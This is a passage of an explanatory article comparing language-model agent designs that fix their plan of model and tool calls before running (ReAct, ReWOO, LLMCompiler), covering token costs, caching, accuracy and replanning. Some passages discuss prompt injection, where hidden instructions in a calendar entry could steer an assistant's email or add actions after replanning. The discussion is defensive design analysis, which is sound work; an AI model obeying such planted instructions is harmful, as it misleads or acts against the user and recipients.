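# Agent plans that fix the graph of model calls before the run: what the graph decides and what the called models decide

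## What does it mean to fix the call graph before the run?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task, usually one that involves actions such as searching the web, reading files or sending email. Many agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last. Others start from a complete plan, written by a model or a person, which an ordinary program then runs. The plan's call graph consists of its steps and the connections from each step's output to the steps that use it. Some steps may be calls to language models, which still make decisions after the plan is written.

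### Model calls, tool calls and the ReAct loop

For a programmer, a language model takes in a string of text, the prompt, and returns more text. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) defines it in roughly those words. The model usually has no memory between calls, so developers who use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, have to send the whole conversation again with each request (Anthropic, *API usage primer for Claude*).

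A tool call lets a model's text cause actions. The developer gives the model a list of operations and the inputs each one accepts. When the model's reply contains a request in the agreed format, such as the name of a search function and a query, the developer's code runs the function and puts the result into the next prompt. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model itself executes nothing. Ordinary code handles every request before any action occurs, so it can block the request.

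*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the ReAct loop, which repeats this exchange until the task is done. At each step, the model writes a short piece of reasoning (a "thought") and then an action, and the environment returns an observation. All three are added to the context, which the model uses to choose its next action. In the paper's notation, the context at step t is c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), the observations and actions so far. The agent draws its next action from a policy π(a_t | c_t), which gives the probability of each possible action in that context.

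For question answering, Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on the page, and finish with an answer. Because finishing is an action, the model also decides when the run ends, up to a cap on the number of steps. Any observation can change any later action, so the model can recover when a search comes back empty. But Yao and colleagues also describe runs in which the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

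### The same kind of work as a graph

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give a small example that will serve throughout. A user asks an assistant with access to a calendar and an email account to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. The planner, meaning the model or person that writes the graph before the run, can answer with a program of three lines (the variable names here are changed from the original):

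```
schedule = calendar.read(today)
message  = LLM("format this data", schedule)
email.write(message, "john.doe@company.com")
```

Each line is a node, one step of the graph. A node may call an ordinary function, a tool, a language model or a whole agent. Here the first and third nodes call tools, and the second calls a model. An edge connects two nodes when the output of one becomes an input of the other. This graph is a chain with two edges. The calendar node passes the schedule to the formatting node, which passes a message to the email node. The planner wrote John's address and the words "format this data" directly into the plan, so neither needs an edge.

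It helps to specify which input of a node an edge leads to. *GenDAG* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system that plans image generation, represents an edge as a triple (u, v, p), meaning that the output of node u goes to the named argument p of node v. In the calendar program, the message goes into the body of the email, not the recipient field. A graph that recorded only "format before sending" would leave out that detail. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) records order and data flow separately, with one list of steps that a node must wait for and another that maps fields of earlier results to the node's parameters.

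The names `schedule` and `message` are placeholders for outputs that are not yet known. Other systems write them as #E1 or $1. Planning ahead depends on placeholders because the planner knows where the calendar's contents will come from but does not need to know what they are.

Suppose the second line called an assistant that had access to the calendar and the web and could look things up as many times as it chose before returning the message. The line would then be an agent node, which runs a model in a loop with tools so that the model chooses its own further steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* contrasts such agents with workflows, in which code written in advance directs the models and tools. A graph that contains an agent node is still a workflow, but the model inside that node works as an agent.

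All this assumes that the plan controls the program that runs it, which is not true of everything called a plan. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that a graph can either support a model's reasoning about execution or directly govern the execution. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had a model write a plan and gave it, as text, to an ordinary ReAct loop. On three of their four benchmarks, the loop carried out the planned steps in order in 12–45% of runs, depending on the model (the abstract gives 22–45%, which leaves out the weakest pairing). On the fourth, a set of web-browsing tasks, it did so in 42–68%. The loop followed longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, it followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps and 5–21% of those with six or seven.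 These figures are rough, since the scoring program's results matched those of human annotators only modestly, and the annotators agreed no better with each other. Still, a plan in the prompt is evidently closer to advice than to control. The experiment also used executors built for each type of plan, which dispatch the steps themselves and so guarantee their order. Only plans run this way count as fixed graphs here.

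### The decisions in a run

The decisions in a run are either fixed, meaning the planner makes them while writing the graph, or open, meaning the graph leaves them to be made during the run. The table covers ten decisions for the calendar program and, for comparison, for a ReAct loop given the same request.

| Decision | The three-line program | A ReAct loop |
|---|---|---|
| Which operations occur | Fixed: one calendar read, one model call, one email | Open, within the list of tools |
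| In what order | Fixed | Open |
| Which output feeds which input | Fixed | Open |
| The values of the arguments | Partly fixed (the day, the instruction to the model, the recipient); the text to format and the email body are open | Open |
| Which branch the run takes | No branch to choose | Open at every step |
| How often a loop repeats | No loop | Open, up to a cap |
| What each model call says | Open | Open |
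| Which tools an agent node uses | No agent node | Open: the whole run is one agent node |
| When to stop | Fixed: after the third line | Open, up to a cap |
| What the final answer is | Open: the wording of the email | Open |

The three lines leave only two values open. One is the text the formatting model writes, which becomes an argument to `email.write` and the whole content of the email John receives. The other is the text to format, which comes from the calendar and so from whoever wrote the entries. That may include people outside the company who sent invitations.

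Three of the rows look fixed only because the example has nothing in them, and adding one line to the plan could let a model decide part of any of them. If the planner adds "if the model judges the day to be full, also email the assistant", the planner has fixed what happens on each branch, but a model picks the branch. If the program instead sends a separate note to every person the model finds in the schedule, the planner has fixed what happens for each person, but the model's output determines how many notes are sent. An agent node leaves more to the model, since most of the right-hand column applies again while the node runs. Counting fixed rows is therefore a poor way to measure how much a graph controls, because a graph can fix nearly all of its own shape and still have a single node where all the consequential choices are made.

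### Who writes the graph

In *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) sort systems of this kind by whether their structure is determined before deployment, before a particular run, or during the run. They also distinguish three things that people tend to confuse: a reusable template, the graph that a given run uses, and the trace, which is the record of what happened during the run. A ReAct run also has a graph in this sense, but nobody can draw it until the run is over.

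In *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng et al., 2023), a model writes a new graph for each request before any tool has responded. LLMCompiler, from *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon et al., 2024), works the same way but runs independent steps at the same time and can return to the planner for a new graph. A graph written for a single request can fit it closely, but it is untested before the run unless something checks it.

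A programmer can instead write the graph once for all future requests. In DSPy, a framework for doing this, the programmer writes the control flow in Python, with ordinary if statements and loops, and calls the model through modules at chosen points. People can take their time reading and testing this code, but a request that needs a step the programmer didn't anticipate won't get it.

A mixture of the two has been widely available since May 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, can write a JavaScript program for a task and have a separate runtime execute it, a feature Anthropic presented in *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. Most nodes in these scripts are whole agents, and a run uses dozens to hundreds of them. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the script determines what runs next, instead of Claude deciding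 turn by turn. A user who likes the result can save the script as a command and run it again with new inputs. A graph that a model planned for one request then becomes more like a programmer's template, although a programmer may never have read it.

### Why anyone fixes a graph

The earliest reason to fix the call graph before the run was to reduce token costs. Because the model keeps no memory between calls, a ReAct loop has to resend its history at every turn. If the standing instructions take c tokens (the word fragments that models read and providers bill for) and each step adds k more, turn i sends c + ik tokens, and n turns together send nc + kn(n+1)/2, which grows with the square of n. With k at about a thousand, Guerin and Guerin estimate roughly 63,000 tokens for a task with 7 tool calls and roughly 250,000 for one with 18. A planner that writes the whole plan at once avoids most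 of this repetition. Xu and colleagues reported that their planner used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct, averaged over six benchmarks, with the GPT-3.5 model of the time.

The saving has held up with newer models. Bai and colleagues compared their planned graphs with a ReAct agent that had the same models and operations. Scores on two image-generation benchmarks were within half a point of each other (88.7 against 88.3, and 89.3 against 89.6), and the planned version used 60% and 54% of the ReAct agent's tokens. It made only 12–14% fewer model requests, so most of the saving came from shorter prompts. Planned runs still relied on models, averaging about 54 requests each on the first benchmark.

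Speed is a less dependable gain. Independent steps can run in parallel, and Kim and colleagues measured runs up to 3.7 times faster than ReAct's, but writing a plan takes time. Guerin and Guerin tested KAIJU, which plans first and may add steps later. It was slower than ReAct on simple queries, about as fast on moderate ones, and faster on queries that needed a lot of data gathered in parallel.

People and programs can also inspect a graph that exists before the run. GenDAG runs 17 automatic checks on each plan before it generates an image, including checks that the graph has no cycles and that every input gets the right type of data. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can check a step-by-step agent's choices in advance, since it never forms a complete plan. They also say that their checker tests only whether the parts fit together. Whether the content is right still depends on the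 models. In Claude Code, a person can view the raw script from the approval prompt, although in some permission modes the run starts without this prompt.

These gains come with a loss of flexibility, which can hurt performance badly in unpredictable environments. Oota and colleagues tested an executor that wrote a full plan and never revised it. With DeepSeek-V4, it solved 56% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 48% for a ReAct loop with the plan in its prompt and 84% for an executor that split the task into subgoals and handed them to worker agents.

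Security is probably the strongest reason for an assistant that reads other people's messages to accept that loss. In a ReAct loop, whatever the model reads can influence what it does next, including text that someone planted to influence it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email and calendar assistant seldom needs untrusted data to choose or order its actions, so fixing the actions and their order in advance should limit it little. A calendar entry with hidden instructions then cannot add a fourth line to the program, though it can still change what John reads.

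## What does a ReWOO plan settle, and what do its workers and solver decide?

ReWOO, short for "reasoning without observation", was an early system for planning a whole task in advance. Its planner writes the steps, its workers carry them out, and its solver writes the answer.

### From question to answer

The planner is a single call to a language model. Its prompt describes the available tools, gives some worked examples (exemplars) and ends with the user's task. The model replies with a list of steps. Each step has a sentence explaining its purpose and a line that names a tool, gives the tool's input and assigns the result to a placeholder. One question in Xu and colleagues' paper asks who made the 1989 comic book whose film version featured the actor Jon Polito. Without the explanatory sentences, and with some wording shortened, the plan was:

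```
#E1 = Wikipedia[Jon Raymond Polito]
#E2 = LLM[Name the 1989 comic book. Context: #E1]
#E3 = Wikipedia[#E2 film version]
#E4 = LLM[Who made #E2? Context: #E3]
```

The workers are the tools. An ordinary program goes through the plan's lines in order, replaces each placeholder with the text stored under it, calls the tool and stores the result. `Wikipedia` looks up a page. `LLM` is one call to a language model that has no tools of its own, so it is not an agent node. Despite its name, ReWOO's `Calculator` is also a language model, which writes a short program to do the arithmetic.

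After the last line, the solver, another model call, receives the task and all the explanatory sentences and results. Its prompt includes instructions to use them "with caution", because long evidence might include irrelevant material, and to reply with the answer alone. Xu and colleagues found that the phrase "with caution" improved performance. They think the solver can handle simple tasks by itself and partly make up for failures by the planner or the workers.

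In the Polito run, the Wikipedia page listed several of his films, including *The Rocketeer* and *The Crow*. The model at #E2 chose *The Rocketeer*. The program then looked up that film, the model at #E4 named Dave Stevens as the comic's creator, and the solver gave his name as the answer. That answer is almost certainly wrong. According to the page stored under #E3, Stevens sold the film rights in 1983, whereas *The Crow* is based on a James O'Barr comic that first appeared in 1989. The ReAct loop also chose *The Rocketeer*, so planning ahead did not cause the error.

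### What the four lines leave open

The planner fixed the tools, their order and how outputs passed between them. It also fixed where the run ended, because the solver always runs after the last line. ReWOO's notation has no branches or loops, so there were no branches or repetition counts to choose. The plan left open mostly the content of the placeholders, which mattered more in this run than anything in the plan. The model's choice of film at #E2 determined which page the program looked up at #E3, so a different choice could have led the same four-line plan to O'Barr.

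A worker can also misread clear text. In another run, a search returned the part of the 2023 State of the Union address in which President Biden congratulates Chuck Schumer on another term as Senate Majority Leader. The plan correctly passed this text to an `LLM` worker to summarise the roles of Schumer and Mitch McConnell, but the worker replied that McConnell was the majority leader and Schumer the minority leader.

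In both examples, the open values affect only an answer, but such values can also determine an action. For a request to email the computer scientist Yann LeCun, the planner wrote a Google search for his address and put the result, #E3, in the recipient field of the `Email` tool. In the calendar example, by contrast, the planner wrote John Doe's address into the plan itself. The search for LeCun's address returned only the endings of three addresses, such as "@lecun.org", but the `Email` tool still reported that it had sent the email.

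Plans also contain assumptions that the graph can't correct. Xu and colleagues describe plans with one call to look up a person on Wikipedia and a second call to a model to extract the person's age from the page. If the page doesn't give an age, the program still makes the second call, and the model has to decide what to return.

### The token bill, with and without caching

Let C be the number of tokens in the standing instructions, S in the exemplars and Q in the question. Let k be the number of steps and t_j the length of step j, including its result. Xu and colleagues derive these totals for the input tokens:

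```
ReAct:  k(C + S + Q) + Σ_{j=1}^{k−1} (k − j)·t_j
ReWOO:  2(C + Q) + S + Σ_{j=1}^{k} t_j
```

The sum in the ReAct total counts the resent history, with k − 1 copies of the first step, k − 2 of the second, and so on. ReWOO calls the planner once and the solver once. Only the solver reads the results, and it reads each one once.

Suppose the instructions take 300 tokens, the exemplars 700, the question 50 and each step 200. With four steps, ReAct sends 4 × 1,050 + 200 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 5,400 tokens, and ReWOO sends 2 × 350 + 700 + 800 = 2,200. With eight steps, the totals are 14,000 and 3,000. The ReWOO formula leaves out the tokens that the `LLM` workers read, which in the Polito plan include two Wikipedia pages, but Xu and colleagues counted those tokens in their experiments.

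Prompt caching, now offered by model providers, changes this comparison a great deal. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens. This suits a ReAct loop well because each prompt is the previous one with new text at the end. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a price of 1.25 times the normal input rate for storing tokens. Reading them back costs 0.1 times the normal rate on most Claude models, 0.05 times on Opus 5.5 and 0.025 times on Fable 5.2. On its recent models, OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the normal rate for storing tokens, and 0.1 or 0.05 times for reading them.

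With four steps, 1,650 of the loop's 5,400 tokens are new and 3,750 are repeats. At a read price of 0.1, the loop costs as much as 1,650 × 1.25 + 3,750 × 0.1 ≈ 2,438 ordinary tokens. The table gives the cost of one run in ordinary input tokens, assuming the cache starts empty.

| | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReWOO, no caching | 2,200 | 3,000 |
| ReAct, no caching | 5,400 | 14,000 |
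| ReAct, cached reads at 0.1 | 2,438 | 4,218 |
| ReAct, cached reads at 0.05 | 2,250 | 3,640 |
| ReAct, cached reads at 0.025 | 2,156 | 3,351 |

Caching can't save ReWOO much within a run, because its planner and solver prompts begin differently. But a busy service can keep the instructions and exemplars cached between requests for either design. At a read price of 0.1, both designs then cost about 1,300 with four steps. With eight steps, ReWOO costs 2,100 and ReAct about 3,070. The 1,000 shared tokens are enough for the newest Claude models, which require at least 512, but just short of OpenAI's minimum of 1,024.

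Measured savings from caching grow with the length of the stable part of the prompt. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, ran web-research agents on four models and found that caching cut costs by 41–80% when the standing instructions took 10,000 tokens, and typically by 10–45% when they took 500 to 2,000. A timestamp at the start of the prompt prevents any reuse.

Caching also doesn't reduce the cost of output tokens, which are five times as expensive as input tokens on current Claude models. A reasoning model in a ReAct loop may reason at length before every action. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that such models also used fewer output tokens when they planned ahead, because they did their long reasoning once, plus a little more when they had to revise the plan. For short tasks, the reduction in output tokens may now be the larger part of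 the saving.

### Accuracy with GPT-3.5

Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct and with two ways of prompting the model without tools. Direct prompting asks for the answer, and chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step before answering. The table shows the percentage of answers that a GPT-4 grader accepted on the six public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Direct | Chain of thought | ReAct | ReWOO |
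|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several pages) | 37.8 | 41.6 | 40.8 | 42.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 80.6 | 78.6 | 59.4 | 66.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.8 | 67.4 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several facts) | 64.6 | 56.0 | 64.6 | 66.6 |
| PhysicsQuestions (high-school physics) | 52.8 | 62.2 | 64.1 | 66.0 |
| SportsUnderstanding (plausibility of sports statements) | 68.0 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 61.3 |

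On HotpotQA, ReWOO used about 1,986 tokens per question and ReAct about 9,795. ReWOO's accuracy was 1.6 points higher, but a gap that small on 1,000 questions could easily be chance. The order reverses under exact match, which requires the same wording as the reference answer (30.4% for ReWOO, 32.2% for ReAct). The abstract's "4% accuracy improvement" on HotpotQA is a relative figure. Across the six benchmarks, the accuracy gains in the paper's table average 2.6 points, although the text gives 4.4. The results support the claim that ReWOO used far fewer tokens than ReAct and was about as accurate, perhaps slightly more so.

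Tools may not help at all on some of these tasks. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 scored 14 points higher with no tools than with ReWOO. When Xu and colleagues gave both methods more tools on HotpotQA, accuracy generally fell. They looked at 20 questions that ReWOO answered correctly with two tools but wrongly with seven. In 17 of them, it had misused a tool, for instance by searching for a celebrity on Yelp, a site for restaurant reviews. ReWOO's planner chooses the tools, so if it chooses the wrong one, the solver can at best ignore the result.

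### When the tools return nothing

In a further test on HotpotQA, Xu and colleagues made every tool return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy fell from 40.8% to zero, while ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. They present ReWOO's smaller drop as a sign of robustness.

The 13.2% must have come from somewhere other than the tools. The most likely source is what the solver's model remembered from training, though this is an inference from the scores that the experiment didn't test. In some cases, the planner might have written a correct guess into the plan. The solver answered only about a third as many questions correctly as the same model did when asked directly (37.8%), perhaps because a list of failed lookups made it less likely to guess.

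One of the printed TriviaQA runs makes the inference more plausible. The question was about the rapper on a single by the singer Melanie C. The Wikipedia lookup failed and returned only a list of similar titles, none of which named the rapper, but the `LLM` worker still correctly named Lisa "Left Eye" Lopes. The plan then looked up Lopes's page and asked a model whether she had died in a car accident. The planner had connected that question to the wrong placeholder, so the model received her name as context instead of the page, but it still correctly answered "Yes." A reader who saw only the graph would think both answers came from Wikipedia.

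Whether this counts as robustness depends on what the user wants. In a trivia game, a remembered answer is better than none. Someone who needs a sourced answer would be better off knowing that the search had failed, but ReWOO's solver is instructed to give the answer with no extra words.

Xu and colleagues also read 100 failed HotpotQA runs for each method and gave each run one or more labels. They labeled 76 of the ReAct runs and 51 of the ReWOO runs as bad reasoning, meaning that the steps misled or drifted from the question. When a tool failed, ReAct often alternated between it and a second tool until it ran out of space. ReAct reached GPT-3.5's limit of 4,096 tokens in 18 of the runs, and ReWOO never did. Current models accept far longer prompts, so that advantage has mostly disappeared.

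ReWOO had more failures of two other types. The Wikipedia tool failed to find relevant material in 29 ReWOO runs, against 20 for ReAct. The fixed plan kept ReWOO from straying from the task, but its solver still missed the answer in 11 runs where the reasoning and tool results were all correct, against 3 such runs for ReAct.

### A room the planner cannot see

Xu and colleagues use a task from the household game ALFWorld to show where their method becomes impractical. The player is in a room with 27 numbered objects, including drawers, shelves, cabinets and a safe, and has to put a vase in the safe. The description doesn't include the vase's location.

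A ReAct loop can look in one place after another and stop when it finds the vase. If the vase is equally likely to be in any of the 26 places other than the safe, this takes about 13 or 14 looks on average, and fewer if the model starts with sensible guesses. A ReWOO planner can't write "stop when you find it", so it has to list all 26 places, and its plan is always as long as the loop's worst case. The planner could add an `LLM` worker that reads the 26 results and names the place where the vase was, but then a model would again make the most important decision.

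The problem persists with newer models. In the ALFWorld tests by Oota and colleagues, the executor that never revised its plan performed much worse than the one that used worker agents. Xu and colleagues themselves concluded that a robust system should connect several models and tools in a graph instead of relying on one method for everything.

### Planning ahead with newer models

GPT-3.5's scores are a poor guide to how current systems perform. In *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026), a ReAct loop with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets an F1 score of 76.9 on HotpotQA (F1 measures overlap with the correct answer), compared with 39.6 in the ReWOO experiments. The newer test was easier in one respect, since each question came with ten paragraphs that included the relevant ones and the model didn't have to find them on Wikipedia.

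The most favourable recent evidence for planning ahead comes from *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, which compares it with planning one step at a time on questions that a model answers by querying structured data. Planning one step at a time had no clear advantage in accuracy, and with Gemini-3-Flash it scored 15.4 and 17.2 points lower on two of the datasets. Planning ahead used two to three times fewer input tokens. Unlike ReWOO's planner, though, the planner in these tests could occasionally write a new plan after seeing results.

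*Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026) tested a stricter design, in which no model runs between tool calls. A model writes the plan, fixed rules fill in the arguments of later calls, and a model interprets the results at the end, with at most one repair of the plan. This design beat ReAct in 16 of 24 model-benchmark pairings. On TriviaQA with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 82% and ReAct scored 52%. On HotpotQA, it lost to ReAct with three of the four models, including GPT-5.4, with which it scored 12% and ReAct scored 36%.

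HotpotQA questions usually require a name from one page to find the next. ReWOO uses an `LLM` worker to extract that name, as at #E2 in the Polito plan, but Enabe's design has no such worker. That may explain the losses, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause. The results are also rough, because each pairing had only 50 questions and a single run, and the ReAct baseline looks weak, scoring zero with Sonnet 4.6 on a set of real Google queries.

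Two studies tested ReWOO on newer models. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared it with ReAct, using GPT-4.1 on ToolBench, a benchmark with thousands of simulated tools. They selected the tools for each task in advance. Averaged over three groups of tasks, ReWOO succeeded on 37.0% and ReAct on 34.1%. ReWOO's lead comes from the smallest group, which has 61 tasks. If every task counts equally, both succeed on about 38%. On the 50 tasks of a second benchmark, API-Bank, ReWOO scored 12% and ReAct 20%. When ReAct could search for more tools during the run, its ToolBench score rose to 53.0%. For these tasks, being able to correct a poor choice of tools mattered more than whether the model planned its calls before or during the run.

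In *Beyond Reactivity*, Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) asked agents to search a worker's emails, calendar and documents for an unreported problem and choose an action to fix it. With GPT-5-mini, ReWOO scored 0.11 out of 1 for the action and ReAct scored 0.06. ReAct found more of the relevant documents, but only 8% of what it retrieved was relevant, against 27% for ReWOO. GPT-5 scored 0.40 with all the documents in its prompt, about 108,000 tokens, and GPT-5-mini did nearly as well. It therefore did better without either method, as the model tested on TriviaQA in 2023 had.

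*Embo-Harness* (2026) reports a robotics experiment in which planning ahead also failed to help. A separate model call divided a manipulation task into subtasks before the robot began, but success did not improve and the runs took longer. This plan fixed less than a ReWOO plan does, since a model still chose the robot's movements within each subtask.

Some developers now train their models for the step-by-step approach. The Chinese company MiniMax built its M2 models to alternate between reasoning and tool calls, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) argues that a model that does all its reasoning first can't adapt to what it observes. The paper's experiment tested only whether it helps to keep the model's earlier reasoning in the prompt from one turn to the next. It did help, most of all in long searches and software engineering.

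## What does LLMCompiler's dependency graph settle, and for how long?

Unlike ReWOO, LLMCompiler runs independent steps at the same time and can write a new plan when the first one doesn't lead to an answer. Running steps in parallel doesn't change the planner's choices, but a new plan can change nearly all of them.

### From a question to a schedule

Kim and colleagues explain the system with a question about market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares: how much would Microsoft's have to grow to exceed Apple's? As in ReWOO, the planner is a single model call. For this question, it could write:

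```
$1 = search("Microsoft market cap")
$2 = search("Apple market cap")
$3 = math("$2 / $1")
$4 = finish()
```

The placeholders $1 and $2 in the third line make the calculation depend on both searches. An ordinary program, the task fetching unit, finds tasks whose inputs are ready, replaces their placeholders with results and sends them to the executor, which runs them in parallel. The last line calls a model that reads the results and writes the answer.

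Suppose the Microsoft search takes 2 seconds, the Apple search 3 and the calculation 1. Run one after another, they take 6 seconds. If both searches start at once, the calculation starts when the slower one ends, and the run takes 4 seconds. A faster Microsoft search would not shorten the run, because the calculation would still have to wait for the Apple search. In general, a task starts when the last of its inputs arrives, so the total time is that of the slowest chain of dependent tasks.

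Planning takes time too. Let p_i be the time a model needs to write task i and e_i the time the task takes to run. For N independent tasks, Kim and colleagues give these totals:

```
ReAct:        Σ (p_i + e_i)
LLMCompiler:  Σ p_i + max e_i
```

If N independent tasks take equally long and planning takes almost no time, LLMCompiler is N times as fast as running them one after another. If planning takes most of the time, there is hardly any speedup. The 3.7-fold speedup over ReAct came from an experiment with eight independent film searches. Planning took 1.88 of LLMCompiler's 5.47 seconds and writing the final answer took 1.62, and neither could run in parallel. The slowest search also took nearly twice as long as the average one.

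LLMCompiler prompts its planner to make the plan as parallel as possible, but the planner writes only one plan. *Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (2026) compared several candidate programs and found that the slowest took 5.3 times as long as the fastest. Its compiler estimates how long each candidate will take and picks the one with the lowest estimate.

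### Same shape, different amounts left open

The market-cap plan fixes the operations, the search queries and the connections between tasks. It also fixes an interpretation of the question by using division, which gives a percentage increase. A user who wanted a dollar amount would need subtraction.

The plan fixes only part of the order. The calculation has to wait for both searches, but either search may finish first. That is harmless for searches, but it could matter if one task saves a file and another emails it. LLMCompiler's planner marks a dependency by using one task's placeholder in another task, so if it leaves the placeholder out, both tasks can start together. In KAIJU, the planner can also set the order with a separate list of steps to wait for.

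The tool that ran the plan's `math` line in the experiments was itself a language model, like ReWOO's `Calculator`. It turned its input into a formula and passed the formula to an ordinary calculator. The search tool returned passages of text, so the model also had to find the right figure in each one. If one passage gives its figure in trillions and the other in billions, and the model doesn't convert them, the answer will be wrong by a factor of a thousand. In *OrchDAG* (2025), a placeholder can name a single field of an earlier result, so a calculation could receive the number without the surrounding text, which would leave the model less to do.

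Kim and colleagues also allow a node to be a whole agent. Two of their example questions have plans of the same shape, in which two independent tasks pass their results to the final model. One question asks whether the filmmakers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and each task is a Wikipedia search. The other asks how the sales forecasts in Apple's and Microsoft's latest annual reports compare, and each task goes to an "analyzer agent". In the table, these agents are assumed to run in a loop with tools.

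| Decision | Two searches | Two analyst agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the run looks up | Fixed: two named people | Open: each agent chooses what to read about its company |
| Number of tool calls | Fixed: two | Open |
| When a task ends | Fixed: after one search | Open: when the agent stops |
| What reaches the final model | The text that the search returned | Whatever the agent wrote |
| The final answer | Open | Open |

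*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to systems that plan first, describes a similar range of executors. The simplest is a loop that calls predefined functions. A more capable one uses a small model to choose the tool and arguments for each step, and the most capable is a ReAct agent that receives the plan's objectives one at a time. A reader of the graph therefore needs to know what each tool name refers to.

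### Tasks that start before the plan is finished

The planner writes tasks in order, so LLMCompiler can stream the plan, starting each task before the plan is finished, as soon as that task is written and its inputs are available.

Suppose the planner needs half a second to write each of the first three lines of the market-cap plan. Without streaming, both searches start at 1.5 seconds and the calculation ends at 5.5. With streaming, the Microsoft search runs from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds and the Apple search from 1 to 4, so the calculation ends at 5. If the planner had written the slower Apple search first, the calculation would have ended at 4.5.

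Streaming saved little time where the tools were fast. It cut the average time from 4.00 to 3.95 seconds on HotpotQA and from 5.64 to 5.47 seconds on the film searches. On ParallelQA, whose questions need both searches and arithmetic, it cut the average from 21.72 to 16.69 seconds, because the slow math tool could run while the planner was still generating the plan.

Someone who wants to approve the whole graph before it runs gives up this head start. In these tests, waiting would have added about five seconds at most, probably less than the person would need to read the plan. An automatic checker can test each line as it arrives, for example to see whether the tool exists and whether the placeholders refer to earlier tasks. But it can't check later lines until they arrive, and by then the first tasks may have finished. A system could compromise by starting searches early and holding back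 emails, purchases and other actions with outside effects until the plan is complete.

Streaming doesn't let tool results influence the plan, because the planner is still in the middle of one model call and nothing the tools return enters its prompt. LLMCompiler has to call the planner again to change the plan in response to them.

### The Game of 24 and a new plan for each round

In the Game of 24, the player makes 24 from four numbers with basic arithmetic, using each number once. For 2, 4, 4 and 7, one solution is 4 × (7 − 4) × 2. In an earlier method, Tree of Thoughts, a model proposes partial solutions that each combine two of the numbers. A model then judges how likely each is to lead to 24, and only the promising ones go on to the next round.

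Kim and colleagues gave LLMCompiler these operations as tools. With the names and arguments shortened, the first plan for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 is:

```
$1 = propose("1 2 3 4")
$2 = evaluate($1)
$3 = select_best($1, $2)
$4 = finish()
```

The selection returns a short list of candidates. One of them adds 1 and 2, which leaves 3, 3 and 4. In the paper's example, the second plan has twelve lines: five proposals (one for each surviving candidate), five evaluations, a selection and the call to `finish`. The planner copies each candidate into the new plan as a constant, so it couldn't have written these lines before the first round ended.

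This is why Kim and colleagues say that a single static graph can't solve the puzzle. The obstacle is partly their notation, which has no loops and uses placeholders that stand for whole outputs. Combining four numbers always takes three operations, so a programmer could write a fixed loop that proposes, evaluates and selects up to three times. Models would still choose the candidates, but no model would need to write a new plan.

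The decision to replan depends on two models. The planner writes `finish` when it predicts that the results will be enough for an answer, or when further planning depends on them. After the tasks have run, the model that `finish` calls reads the results and outputs either an answer or a signal to replan. In this puzzle, it signals a replan if no proposal has reached 24. The planner then uses the intermediate results to write a new graph, and the cycle repeats until there is an answer.

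Each graph therefore applies to only one round of the run. A search result can't add a task during that round, but it can influence which tools run in the next one, with what arguments and in what order. It can't change the list of available tools or undo what has already happened.

LLMCompiler's replanning differs from ReWOO's approach on HotpotQA's bridge questions, in which one fact leads to the next. One asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. LLMCompiler searches for the woman and then replans to search for her position. A ReWOO plan would already contain the second search, with a placeholder for her name. In both systems the name comes from the page returned by the first search, but in LLMCompiler the text of that page also reaches the model that chooses the next tools. In the calendar example, a planner that read the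 calendar before writing a second plan could follow an instruction in an entry and add a fourth line.

Kim and colleagues note that simple cases don't need replanning, since a planner can write an if-else branch in advance. The market-cap plan could give the answer "none" if Microsoft is already worth more, and do the calculation otherwise. The search results would determine which branch runs, but a reviewer could read both branches before the run. With replanning, the reviewer would have to read a new graph each round.

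*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) proposes stricter rules. Each plan has a version number and can't change while that version is in force. When a step fails, the system must retry it and then attempt a local repair before it may write a new version. The rules are meant to prevent endless replanning and to keep a record of which plan governed which action. The proposal is a design without an implementation or experiments.

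The planner's prompt also tends to grow over a long run. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes prompts for robots and similar agents that contain the task, recent observations and actions, records of failures and sometimes messages from other agents. As the prompt grows, replanning becomes slower and its timing less predictable. The paper's system uses a separate controller to decide, each time the agent could replan, whether a new plan justifies calling the planner.

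### Speed, cost and accuracy in 2023

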